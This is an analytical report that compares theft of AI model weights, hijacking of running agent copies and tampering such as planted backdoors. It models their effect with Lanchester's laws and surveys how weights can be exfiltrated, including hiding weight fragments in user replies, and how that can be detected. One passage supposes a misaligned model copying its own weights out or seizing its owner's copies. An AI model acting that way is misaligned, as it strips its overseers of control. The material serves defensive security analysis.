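# Theft, hijacking and tampering: three ways to compromise an AI agent's forces

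## What are an AI agent's forces, and what counts as theft, hijacking or tampering?

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model works towards a goal over many steps. At each step, it picks an action, carries it out through a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and uses the result to pick the next one. If two agents, or the people behind them, come into conflict, each side depends on files, machines and access rights that the other can attack. Copying a rival's model strengthens the attacker, but the rival still has the model. Seizing a rival's working agents strengthens the attacker and weakens the rival. Secretly corrupting those agents leaves the rival relying on software that may fail or act against it.

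An AI agent's forces might consist of a single weights file, 100 running copies, its own compute, a set of credentials and a channel for orders and updates. The weights are the learned numbers that make the model what it is, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can start any number of copies from it. A running copy is a working instance that occupies processors, holds its own instructions and does the work. Compute is the processors on which the copies run. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let copies into accounts and let them use their tools. The channel is especially important because whoever can write to it can redirect all 100 copies at once or replace the weights they run on. In this report, the owner is the side whose forces are attacked and the attacker is the side that attacks them. Either may be an AI agent or the people behind one.

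Economists call a good rival if only one party can use it at a time, like a parking space, and non-rival if many can, like a recipe. The weights are non-rival, because a second holder takes nothing away from the first holder's file. Compute is rival, because a processor busy with one side's work is not doing the other's. A running copy is rival too, partly because it needs compute and partly because it cannot follow two conflicting sets of orders. Credentials and the channel are non-rival, but what they give access to is often rival. Two parties can know the same password, but only one can spend the money in the account it opens. Similarly, two parties can both be able to send valid orders down the channel, but the copies cannot obey both if the orders conflict.

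### Three tests

Theft, hijacking and tampering differ from one another, and from the baseline of plain destruction, in whether the attacker gains forces, whether the owner loses them, and whether the owner knows.

Theft is copying weights without authorisation. Hijacking is taking control of running copies or their command channel, so that the attacker gains the forces the owner loses. Tampering is secretly changing a model, its data or its infrastructure while the owner still relies on it. Destruction disables forces without transferring them to anyone.

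| Attack | Does the attacker gain? | Does the owner lose? | Does the owner know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes, a full copy of the weights | Keeps the file, but is no longer its only holder | Often not |
| Hijacking | Yes, the running copies and whatever they can reach | Yes, the same copies | Perhaps not at first |
| Tampering | Sometimes, influence over forces the owner still runs | Yes, forces it can trust | No, by definition |
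| Destruction | No | Yes | Usually |

The test of knowledge applies differently to tampering than to the other attacks. A theft is still a theft if the owner notices it, but tampering lasts only until the owner discovers it. Once the owner finds the change and stops using the model, the damage looks much more like destruction, since the owner has to repair the model and do without it for a time.

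Hijacking can look like tampering when the attacker is patient. Suppose an attacker gains command of 20 copies but lets them carry on with their normal work for a month, so the owner notices nothing. This is still hijacking, because the attacker can direct the copies at will. It would be tampering if the owner still directed them and the attacker had only altered how they will behave.

### The security triad has no column for control

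Security engineers usually sort attacks by the property they damage: confidentiality, integrity or availability. This triad long predates modern AI, and Otto observes in *Possession* that it is still popular. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply it to AI systems. Confidentiality means that the weights, training data, user inputs and outputs stay private. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure on which the model trains and runs. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Their example threats to these properties are, in order, theft of the weights, a planted backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) and a denial-of-service attack that knocks out a data centre.

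Those examples are theft, tampering and a temporary form of destruction. The division is useful because a defense against one attack may not stop another. In a separate essay, Banerjee points out that even if an owner kept the weights perfectly secret, an attacker who reached the servers could still replace them with a poisoned version.

Hijacking, though, has no column of its own. It can be made to fit as a failure of availability, because the owner cannot use the seized copies, and arguably of integrity as well, because the copies do things the owner never ordered. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an integrity violation in generative AI broadly enough to allow for hijacking, as an attack that forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker.

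But squeezing capture into either category loses what matters most in a conflict, which is who controls the copy. Under availability, a wiped copy and a captured copy count the same, although the captured one now works for the other side. Under integrity, the capture may not count as a failure at all, because the copy can still have the right weights and all its skills, and can be faithfully carrying out orders that came through the proper channel from the wrong sender.

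More recent lists have not really filled the gap. NIST adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting round the restrictions that an owner places on a system's outputs. It also describes how hostile text can hijack an agent into taking actions an adversary chose, but does not list control as a goal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, has a longer list of seven goals. It treats privilege escalation (gaining more access than one should have) and persistence (keeping it) as enablers of other goals, which is reasonable if the attacker is a criminal after customer records, but a rival agent's whole aim may be to control the copies.

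In this report, "hijacking" means any seizure of running copies or their channel. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST uses "agent hijacking" more narrowly, for hiding malicious instructions in data that an agent will read. Here, that technique is one way to hijack an agent.

Donn Parker, a security researcher at SRI International, found a similar gap in the triad decades ago. In *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy* (1995), he added authenticity, utility and possession to the three standard properties, and defended each of the six with a loss that, he argued, no other property covered. He got the idea of possession from cases of stolen small computers. The victims had backups, so they could still get at their information, and the thieves might never have looked at the files, so no secret had necessarily leaked. But the victims had still suffered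 a loss that the triad didn't cover.

Parker's main example is a burglary in which a gang takes every copy of a company's master files, including backups, and demands a ransom. Nobody has read or altered the files, but the company has lost possession of them. Parker uses a dictionary definition of possession: having a thing in one's control or at one's disposal. Later versions of the list call this element "possession or control", which is close to the column needed for hijacking. Parker thought security specialists had missed it because the field was dominated by governments, which treat possession and confidentiality as the same thing.

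Parker also separates possession from exclusive possession. He insists that two or more people can possess the same information at once. Someone who copies a file ends the owner's exclusive possession, but the owner still has the file and can use it. Weight theft resembles this copying. Hijacking resembles the burglary, which ended possession itself. The distinction also helps where confidentiality doesn't, as when an agent runs on weights its developer has published. There are no secret weights to steal, but a hijacker can still take the running copies.

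Parker's scheme fits better than the triad, but still imperfectly. Parker was writing about information, and stolen tapes do nothing until someone uses them, whereas a captured agent keeps working. All six of his properties also describe what the owner stands to lose, so the attacker's gain needs a separate test.

### Presley records and trading code

The difference between copying a thing and taking it came before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Starting around 1976, Paul Dowling and a partner pressed unreleased Elvis Presley recordings onto records without permission and without paying royalties. They shipped thousands of the albums from Los Angeles to Baltimore and Miami. Prosecutors charged Dowling under several laws, including the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines knowing they were stolen.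 Congress had written that act to extend a 1919 law about stolen cars.

The Court held, by six votes to three, that the records were not stolen goods in the statute's sense. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that a copyright infringer does not take physical control of the copyright, "nor does he wholly deprive its owner of its use". These two points roughly match the tests of gain and loss. Hijacking an agent's copies deprives the owner of them, as stealing a car does, whereas copying its weights leaves the owner with the originals, as Dowling's copying of the songs did.

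A later case about computer code is closer to AI. On his last day at Goldman Sachs in June 2009, the programmer Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's high-frequency trading code to a server in Germany. A jury convicted him, but the Second Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). On the stolen-property charge, the court relied on *Dowling*, reasoning that Aleynikov had not assumed physical control over anything when he took the code and that Goldman could still use it.

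Neither ruling makes copying lawful or harmless. Both depend on the wording of particular statutes, and Dowling did not appeal his convictions for copyright infringement. American trade-secret law, by contrast, treats copying as theft. The U.S. Department of Justice explains in *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element One*, an archived guide for prosecutors, that even if the original never leaves the owner's control, copying it "may effectively destroy the value of what is left".

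A current AI case follows that approach. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information. The judge later threw out seven counts of economic espionage for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, but found that the evidence supported the trade-secret theft verdict (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

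"Theft" is a fair word for copying weights if readers understand that the victim still has them.

### Four cases near the border

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. The distiller sends questions, collects the answers and trains on them, without touching the original model's weights. NIST classifies model extraction, a closely related attack, under privacy, and cites earlier work showing that an attacker cannot recover the exact model but can build a different one that performs similarly. Much as in theft, the attacker gains something and the owner's file stays in place. But distillation falls outside the definition of theft used here because no weights have moved, regardless of the dispute over whether to call it theft. It also differs from theft in what the owner can see, because the owner's own copies of the model answered the questions and may have logged them.

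Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, alongside states and insiders, so a model could itself be the attacker and copy its own weights out. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls the broader event adversarial loss of control, in which an advanced AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control. If the people who run the model count as the owner, a copy that sends the weights to an outside server has committed theft, though the file it leaves behind still works. If the copies on the owner's machines also stop taking orders, the model has hijacked them from the inside. If the agent itself counts as the owner, moving its own weights somewhere safer is not theft, because it has only rearranged its forces.

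Stealing credentials looks like theft and often leads to hijacking. The *Aleynikov* opinion cites an earlier case in which another appeals court held that the codes truckers used to collect money transfers at truck stops were information, not goods. The same seems true of an agent's keys. Copying a key leaves the owner with the key, and the harm depends on what the key opens. If it opens the place where the weights are stored, theft may follow. If it opens the command channel, the thief can hijack every copy that takes commands through it. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen key can be cancelled if the owner finds out in time.

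The last case is a copy that nobody can use. Suppose an attacker breaks in and triggers a safeguard, and the copy locks out both the attacker and the owner. Parker describes a similar case, in which a company encrypts its only copy of some valuable information and then accidentally erases the key. The company still possesses the information but can't use it, which Parker classes as a loss of utility. By the tests of gain and loss, locking the copy counts as destruction for as long as the lock holds. The loss may be short, because an owner with physical control of the machines can wipe them and start a fresh copy from the weights. If the attacker holds the key, however, the case is closer to Parker's burglary. The attacker decides whether the copy ever works again and can charge for unlocking it, which makes this a hijacking even if the copy never does any work for the attacker.

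The owner's retaliatory capacity consists of the forces it can still use to strike back after any of these attacks. Deterrence depends on this capacity because a rival that expects a damaging reply has a reason not to attack. The rival acts on its own estimate of the capacity, so it can be deterred by forces that it does not know would fail, and it may not be deterred by working forces that it wrongly believes it has disabled.

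## How does each change the balance of forces?

How hard an owner can strike back depends on how many working copies it has left, how good they are and how many it faces. Suppose two sides start with 100 equally good units each, where a unit is a running copy and the compute it occupies. One side then carries out an attack involving 20 units.

If the attacker and the owner each start with 100 units, destroying 20 of the owner's leaves the attacker ahead 100 to 80, and hijacking 20 leaves it ahead 120 to 80. Theft takes no units from the owner, and it adds to the attacker's only if the attacker has idle compute. If the attacker can run 20 more copies, it leads 120 to 100. If it has no idle compute and its own model is already as good as the stolen one, it gains nothing.

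| Attack | Attacker's units | Owner's units | Lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of 20 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Hijacking of 20 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Theft, idle compute for 20 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Theft, no idle compute | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Each hijacked unit widens the lead by two, because one side gains it and the other loses it. If both sides start with 100 units, an attacker gains a lead of 20 by either destroying 20 of the owner's units or running 20 stolen copies. Destruction gives the better ratio, 100 to 80 rather than 120 to 100, and the difference grows with the scale of the attack. Destroying 50 units leaves the attacker with 100 against 50, while running 50 stolen copies gives it 150 against 100.

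### Lanchester's square law

Whether the lead or the ratio matters more depends on how the two sides fight. *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), by the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, contrasts ancient and modern combat. With swords, one man ordinarily faces one man, so a general with twice as many soldiers can't use them all at once. Guns let many men fire on a few, so each man in the smaller force comes under heavier fire than each man in the larger one.

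MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation of the law that follows for modern combat. Let A and B be the numbers of units on the attacker's and owner's sides. Let a and b be their effectiveness, meaning how many enemy units one unit puts out of action in a given time. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on the size and effectiveness of the other:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

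Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

aA² − bB² = constant

A side's fighting strength is its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers. The gap between the two strengths stays the same throughout the fight, so the side that starts stronger wins. Setting the loser's numbers to zero and solving for the winner's gives the number of survivors.

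A small example makes the square more intuitive. Suppose 100 units fight 80, and each unit disables 0.01 enemy units a minute. In the first minute the larger side loses 0.8 units, or 0.8% of its force, while the smaller side loses one unit, or 1.25%. The ratio moves further in favour of the larger side, and it keeps moving that way.

Applying this law to copies of an AI model is original to this report, as are the worked figures below unless a source is named. For an AI copy, "out of action" might mean crashed, locked out of its accounts or cut off from its processors. The figures assume that the two sides fight until one has nothing left and that neither replaces its losses.

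After destruction, the attacker's margin is 100² − 80² = 3,600, and its square root gives 60 survivors. After hijacking, the margin is 120² − 80² = 8,000, which gives about 89 survivors. After theft, it is 120² − 100² = 4,400, which gives about 66.

The hijacker's margin of 8,000 is exactly the sum of the other two margins. This holds for an attack of any size between sides that start equal, because hijacking takes units from the opponent, as destruction does, and adds them to the attacker's side, as theft does. To finish with 89 survivors by destruction alone, the attacker would have to destroy about 55 units beforehand instead of 20.

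Theft leaves the attacker with more survivors than destruction does, despite giving a worse ratio, because the thief starts with more units. But the thief also loses more, falling from 120 units to 66, a loss of 54. An attacker that begins by destroying 20 units loses 40, and a hijacker loses 31. Theft is therefore better than destruction only for an attacker that cares more about the size of its final force than about its losses.

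Division also weakens a force under this law. In Lanchester's example, a force of 1,000 meets an equal enemy that has split into two groups of 500. It beats one group with 866 men left and, by the same law, has 707 left after beating the other. With 100 units a side, the concentrated force would finish with about 71. An attacker could divide an owner's force in this way by cutting its command channel, if the copies could then no longer help each other. That would be worse for the owner than losing 20 copies outright, even though the attacker would not have touched any copies before the fight.

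### Theft as a gain in quality

A thief often wants the weights because the owner's model is better than the thief's. Suppose each side has 100 units, and the thief's are half as effective as the owner's. The thief's strength is 0.5 × 100² = 5,000 against the owner's 10,000, so the thief loses and the owner has about 71 units left.

Now suppose the thief copies the owner's weights before the fight and runs them on its existing processors in place of its own model, so it needs no idle compute. The sides are now equal, whereas without the theft the thief would clearly have lost. Lanchester notes that an even contest is unstable, since any advantage either side gains tends to grow.

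The thief would have needed about 141 units to reach the same strength with its old model. A side with plenty of compute gains even more from using the stolen weights. With 150 units at half the owner's effectiveness, it would narrowly beat the owner's 100 units and have 50 left, compared with about 112 left if it used the stolen weights.

But theft alone can't give the thief a better model than the owner's, because a copy is at best as good as the original. A thief whose own model is already better gains no quality. To get ahead, the thief must add something, such as further training, better tools or more compute.

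Hijacking has no such ceiling. The captured copies are no better than the owner's remaining ones, but each capture leaves the owner with fewer, and it can lose them all. Suppose the weaker attacker, again with 100 units at half the owner's effectiveness, hijacks 20 of the owner's units, leaving the owner with 80. MacKay shows that a mixed force fights with the average effectiveness of its units, which here is about 0.58. The attacker's strength is therefore about 0.58 × 120², or 8,400, against the owner's 80² = 6,400. The attacker now wins with about 59 units left, and hijacking 15 units would have been enough to reverse the result. This assumes that the attacker keeps the captured units, but the owner may be able to take them back.

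### Tampering as hidden loss

Tampering can have the same effect as destroying copies, but without the owner knowing. Suppose an attacker has secretly changed 20 of the owner's 100 copies so that they will do nothing once a fight starts. The owner thinks it has 100 working copies but fights with 80, and the attacker finishes with 60, the same as if it had openly destroyed the 20.

A milder fault in every copy can do the same damage. If all 100 copies lose 36% of their effectiveness, the owner's strength falls to 0.64 × 100² = 6,400, the same as that of 80 sound copies. Effectiveness has to fall by 36% to match a 20% loss of copies because strength is proportional to effectiveness but to the square of the number of copies.

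When 20 of the owner's copies are dead, the attacker finishes with 60 survivors only if it ignores the dead copies. If it can't tell them from the working ones, it wastes effort on them. By MacKay's rule, the owner then has 100 units with an average effectiveness of 0.8, for a strength of 8,000, and the attacker finishes with about 45 survivors. An attacker that planted the fault probably knows which copies have it, but one that damaged copies at random might not.

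Secrecy also changes what the owner does before the fight. An owner that has seen 20 copies destroyed can replace them, avoid the conflict or settle. If the 20 copies have secretly been made useless instead, the owner thinks the sides are even and may accept a fight it would otherwise have refused.

Tampering can also be a delayed hijacking. Suppose each side has 100 units, and 20 of the owner's contain a backdoor that makes them change sides when they meet a trigger. Until then, they work normally. If the attacker uses the trigger at the start of the fight, it outnumbers the owner 120 to 80 and finishes with 89 units. If it waits until each side is down to 50, with ten backdoored units left on the owner's side, it outnumbers the owner 60 to 40 and finishes with about 45. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the attacker has already lost half its own force when it uses the later trigger.

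Military modellers have studied something close to this. *Lanchester for Cyber* (Schramm and Gaver, 2013) combines Lanchester's equations with an epidemic model to describe a force under fire while malware spreads through its network. *Malware Epidemics Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* (Draeger and Öttl, 2018) also studies self-replicating malware in a Lanchester conflict, using a standard epidemic model that sorts members of a population into susceptible, infected and recovered. Malware takes time to pass from machine to machine, so a force may lose only part of its strength before someone notices. Tampered weights don't need to spread, because every copy the owner runs from them has the fault from the start.

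### How many copies can still strike back?

An owner can deter an attack without being able to win the fight that follows. Suppose that 10 working copies out of 100 would be enough for damaging retaliation. Destroying or hijacking 20 copies would hardly affect the owner's ability to retaliate, since 80 would be left. To prevent damaging retaliation, the attacker would have to put 91 copies out of action, and theft doesn't remove any.

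Now suppose that each copy has a 20% chance of failing when the owner calls on it. If the failures are independent, the owner can expect about 80 copies to work, and the chance that fewer than 10 work is less than one in 10⁵². Even if each copy had an 80% chance of failing, the chance that fewer than 10 work would be only about 0.2%.

A common flaw changes the chance of total failure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the weights contain a defect that stops every copy made from them. On average, 80 of the 100 copies still work, as before, but there is an 80% chance that all of them work and a 20% chance that none do. Running a million copies would still leave a 20% chance of total failure.

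Researchers study a milder form of this problem as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan as showing that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), if an algorithm wrongly turns someone down for a loan, applying to more lenders protects them far less than it would if the lenders' errors were independent. The ordinary mistakes of running copies of a model are perhaps slightly less uniform, because the copies have different instructions and see different data. Errors from a planted defect with a reliable trigger would be closer to perfectly correlated.

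The natural remedy is to run more than one model. If each model has a 20% chance of a disabling flaw, and the flaws are independent, two models will both fail only 4% of the time, and three will all fail 0.8% of the time. But separately made systems tend to fail together more often than that.

Software engineers learned this before there were language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages.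 The programs still had substantial failures in common.

Changing supplier may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models agree with each other more than they agree with the truth, and that the problem is worse among larger models and among models from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found no such company effect in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weak models from the same one. Both papers suggest that stronger models fail more alike, which is a problem for an owner that wants every model in its force to be good. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity. If two models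 each fail 20% of the time, and the second fails in half the cases where the first does, the chance of losing both is 10%, not the 4% it would be if their failures were independent.

However, these studies measured ordinary mistakes, not sabotage. A backdoor planted in one model's weights won't necessarily exist in another developer's model, so a second model is probably a better defence against tampering than against shared blind spots. The exception is when an attacker reaches something both models depend on, such as a dataset or the software that runs them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that models from different developers may share vulnerabilities anyway, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

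### If the square law does not hold

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) sets out the conditions behind the square law: the two sides are exposed to each other, every unit can target the enemy directly, and no reinforcements arrive. AI agents could violate all three. Some copies may sit on networks that the enemy can't reach. An owner that still has its weights and processors may be able to restart a crashed copy in minutes, in which case its strength depends on how many machines it has rather than how many copies are running.

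If the larger side can't use its extra units, Lanchester's linear law fits better. Under this law, a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, not its numbers squared. MacKay gives two military examples, hand-to-hand combat and artillery firing blindly into an area. A similar case for AI agents might be 120 copies that all have to attack through one login page that handles a few requests at a time.

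*Ant warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023) describes tests of how much the battlefield matters. In the video game *Age of Empires II*, a small army of strong knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on open ground. Where water barriers funnelled the swordsmen, nine knights could kill up to 70. The researchers then put 20 large Australian meat ants against up to 200 small Argentine ants, in plain plastic containers or in containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips, as Lanchester's laws predict.

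Under the linear law, the attacker's survivors equal its lead, which is 20 after destruction or theft and 40 after hijacking. Hijacking is still the most valuable attack, but theft is no longer more valuable than destruction.

Quality matters more under the linear law. As *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) explains, a side can no longer make up for poor skill with a small increase in numbers. An attacker whose model is half as good as the owner's needs 200 units to match the owner's 100, compared with 141 under the square law. Stolen weights are therefore more valuable to a weak attacker, and hijacked copies are less valuable. With 100 half-quality units and 20 hijacked ones, the attacker has a strength of 70 against the owner's 80 and loses. It would have to hijack 26 to win, but copying the weights still brings it level. Tampering with every copy also becomes more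 attractive, since making them all 20% less effective does as much harm as destroying 20 of the owner's 100 copies.

Simulations of drone swarms give some idea of which law might fit autonomous forces. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated battles in which one swarm attacked a valuable target and another defended it. The attackers' effective number rose in direct proportion to their actual number, but only with about the 0.6 power of their rate of fire relative to the defenders'. This is much nearer the square law, which implies a power of 0.5, than the linear law, which implies a power of 1. By the paper's formula, 100 attackers that lose half their rate of fire are as effective as about 66 firing at the full rate. The square law would give 71 and the linear law 50.

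In the same simulations, other factors could easily outweigh the number of drones on each side. In one battle, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons. The attackers destroyed every defender and the target because they steered around the enemy and the defenders did not. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm was in effect 10 to 100 times larger. Clark and colleagues limit their findings to the scenario they simulated, and drones that shoot at each other in open space are at best a loose analogy for software agents.

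Modellers still use Lanchester's equations, and *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and colleagues, 2026) extends them to a swarm attacking a layered defence. But MacKay reports that the equations do not fit the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes very well, and that the best-fitting exponents vary so much between battles that this type of model is little use for predicting any particular one. Lanchester himself accepted that morale, leadership and chance could change an outcome, and that the law breaks down when only a few fighters are left. Epstein, in *The Calculus of Conventional War*, rejects the equations as a fundamentally implausible picture of combat and proposes others.

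A more basic objection is that a conflict between AI agents may not involve attrition. Agents might spend most of their effort breaking into systems and defending them, and copies might rarely disable one another. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (Spey and Rogozinski, 2024), produced for the U.S. Navy, models combat as interactions between network intruders and defenders, and checks the results against real-world data.

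Two simple models can be used to check the ledger without modelling attrition. One is the Tullock contest, in which each side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of their forces. In the form given by *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), side i's chance is rᵢ^γ / (rᵢ^γ + rⱼ^γ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two sides' resources and γ sets how much an advantage in resources matters. The other is the Colonel Blotto game, which Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, recommend for problems such as cyber defence. Two players divide limited budgets among many simultaneous contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins its prize. In a popular variant called General Lotto, players need to keep to their budgets only on average. The stronger side's expected share of the prizes is then one minus half the ratio of the weaker budget to the stronger.

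| Model | Destruction | Hijacking | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law, attacker's survivors | 60 | 89 | 66 |
| Linear law, attacker's survivors | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Tullock contest, γ = 1, attacker's chance of winning | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| Tullock contest, γ = 2, attacker's chance of winning | 61% | 69% | 59% |
| General Lotto, attacker's share of prizes | 60% | 67% | 58% |

Hijacking helps the attacker most in every row. Theft and destruction always give similar results, and which is better depends on the model, so the gap between 66 and 60 is weak evidence that one is better than the other. Hijacking's advantage also looks smaller when the forces don't fight to the finish. In a Tullock contest with γ = 1, hijacking 20 units raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50% to only 60%.

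All of these models treat units as interchangeable, which may be their least realistic feature. Paarporn and Marden describe versions of the Blotto game for networks in which one weak point can cause a cascade of failures, or in which a side must hold everything or lose everything. In such a conflict, capturing the one copy that holds the keys to the command channel could be worth more than capturing 20 others.

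## What does a thief gain from copied weights, and does the owner lose anything?

In the calculations above, the thief already has the owner's weights. A real thief first has to get a file of several terabytes past the owner's defences, and then needs enough compute to run the model.

### Getting the weights out

Much of the public work on weight theft builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. The researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a flaw in outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, picking up faint signals from electronic equipment, and an armed break-in. Blocking one method does little against the rest. For example,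 good encryption on the main server won't protect a second copy of the weights left on a less secure one.

RAND also set out five security levels, based on the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders |
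| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In 2024, RAND concluded that no company could yet reach level 5. The experts mostly agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require, but not on what levels 4 and 5 require. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

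*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3, which is not enough to stop a capable state. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Access to the model does not mean the group had its weights.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND study's first author, Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts some of the requirements, starting with those that take years to prepare, so that companies could meet them by 2028 or 2029. It puts the machines that hold the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, and anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

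*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the reason for output limits. If only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, a thief can't steal more than that over the network, no matter how it broke in. But a company with customers has to send them data, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether to limit it. Some thought output limits would be extremely useful and barely affect customers, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly harm legitimate use.

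Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled how long a theft would take under these conditions. In their scenario, an attacker has broken into the server that answers users' questions but can't carry out a drive. It therefore hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies to accounts that it controls. The number of days it needs is

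T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits that each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data.

Brown and colleagues based their estimates loosely on GPT-4, assuming a model with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. In their scenario, the attacker controls up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of 100 million daily users, and can hide data in up to a tenth of the output. The attacker might also compress the weights to 1/32 of their original size. The times below are this report's own calculations from those figures, using the upper limits for accounts and hidden data.

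| What each account receives per day | Time to steal the full file | Time at 1/32 of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output the server sends matters even more than compression, because a model that produces video gives a thief far more data to hide the weights in than one that only writes. The number of accounts matters just as much. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, stealing the compressed file through text alone would take about 51 years.

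A slow theft is also more likely to fail. If the owner has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, the attacker has an 83% chance of going undetected for 188 days but only a 0.25% chance for 6,000. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the extra risk from working faster. The shortest times in the table are therefore probably too favourable to the thief, because a server that suddenly sends out its whole model in hidden form should be easier to catch.

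The compression figure may also be favourable to the thief, because a thief that relies on heavy compression may end up with a noticeably worse model than the owner's. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per parameter and then retrained it briefly to repair the damage. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%, compared with 56.5% for the original. At 0.58 bits, close to the 1/32 in the table, it scored only 48.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model, which they retrained for less time, fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits. They found signs that larger models compress better, but for the largest they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked.

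The owner can also check outgoing replies for hidden data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose doing this on a separate, trusted machine with the same model and the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The trusted machine should choose almost exactly the same words, so words that someone has changed to carry hidden data stand out. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the output. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy server would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

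Rinberg and colleagues point out that after months or years of slow leakage, the stolen model may no longer be worth having. An owner that replaces its best model every few months therefore only needs to make theft slow enough, rather than impossible.

### Taking know-how or answers instead

A rival can learn a lot from an owner without touching the weights by stealing algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this kind of theft. It reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date could steal the newer ones and get as much from 100 processors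 as it used to get from 300.

Stolen weights give a thief one model it can run immediately, whereas stolen techniques only help with models it trains afterwards, but can improve all of them. A rival with a lot of compute and mediocre researchers might prefer the techniques, while one that needs a strong model soon would prefer the weights. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

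Techniques are harder to guard than weights. An owner can keep its weights on a few servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents and what its staff know, and some are simple enough to pass on in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain them. The experts they consulted thought that many of the ways that rely on people, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference, were highly feasible even for weak attackers.

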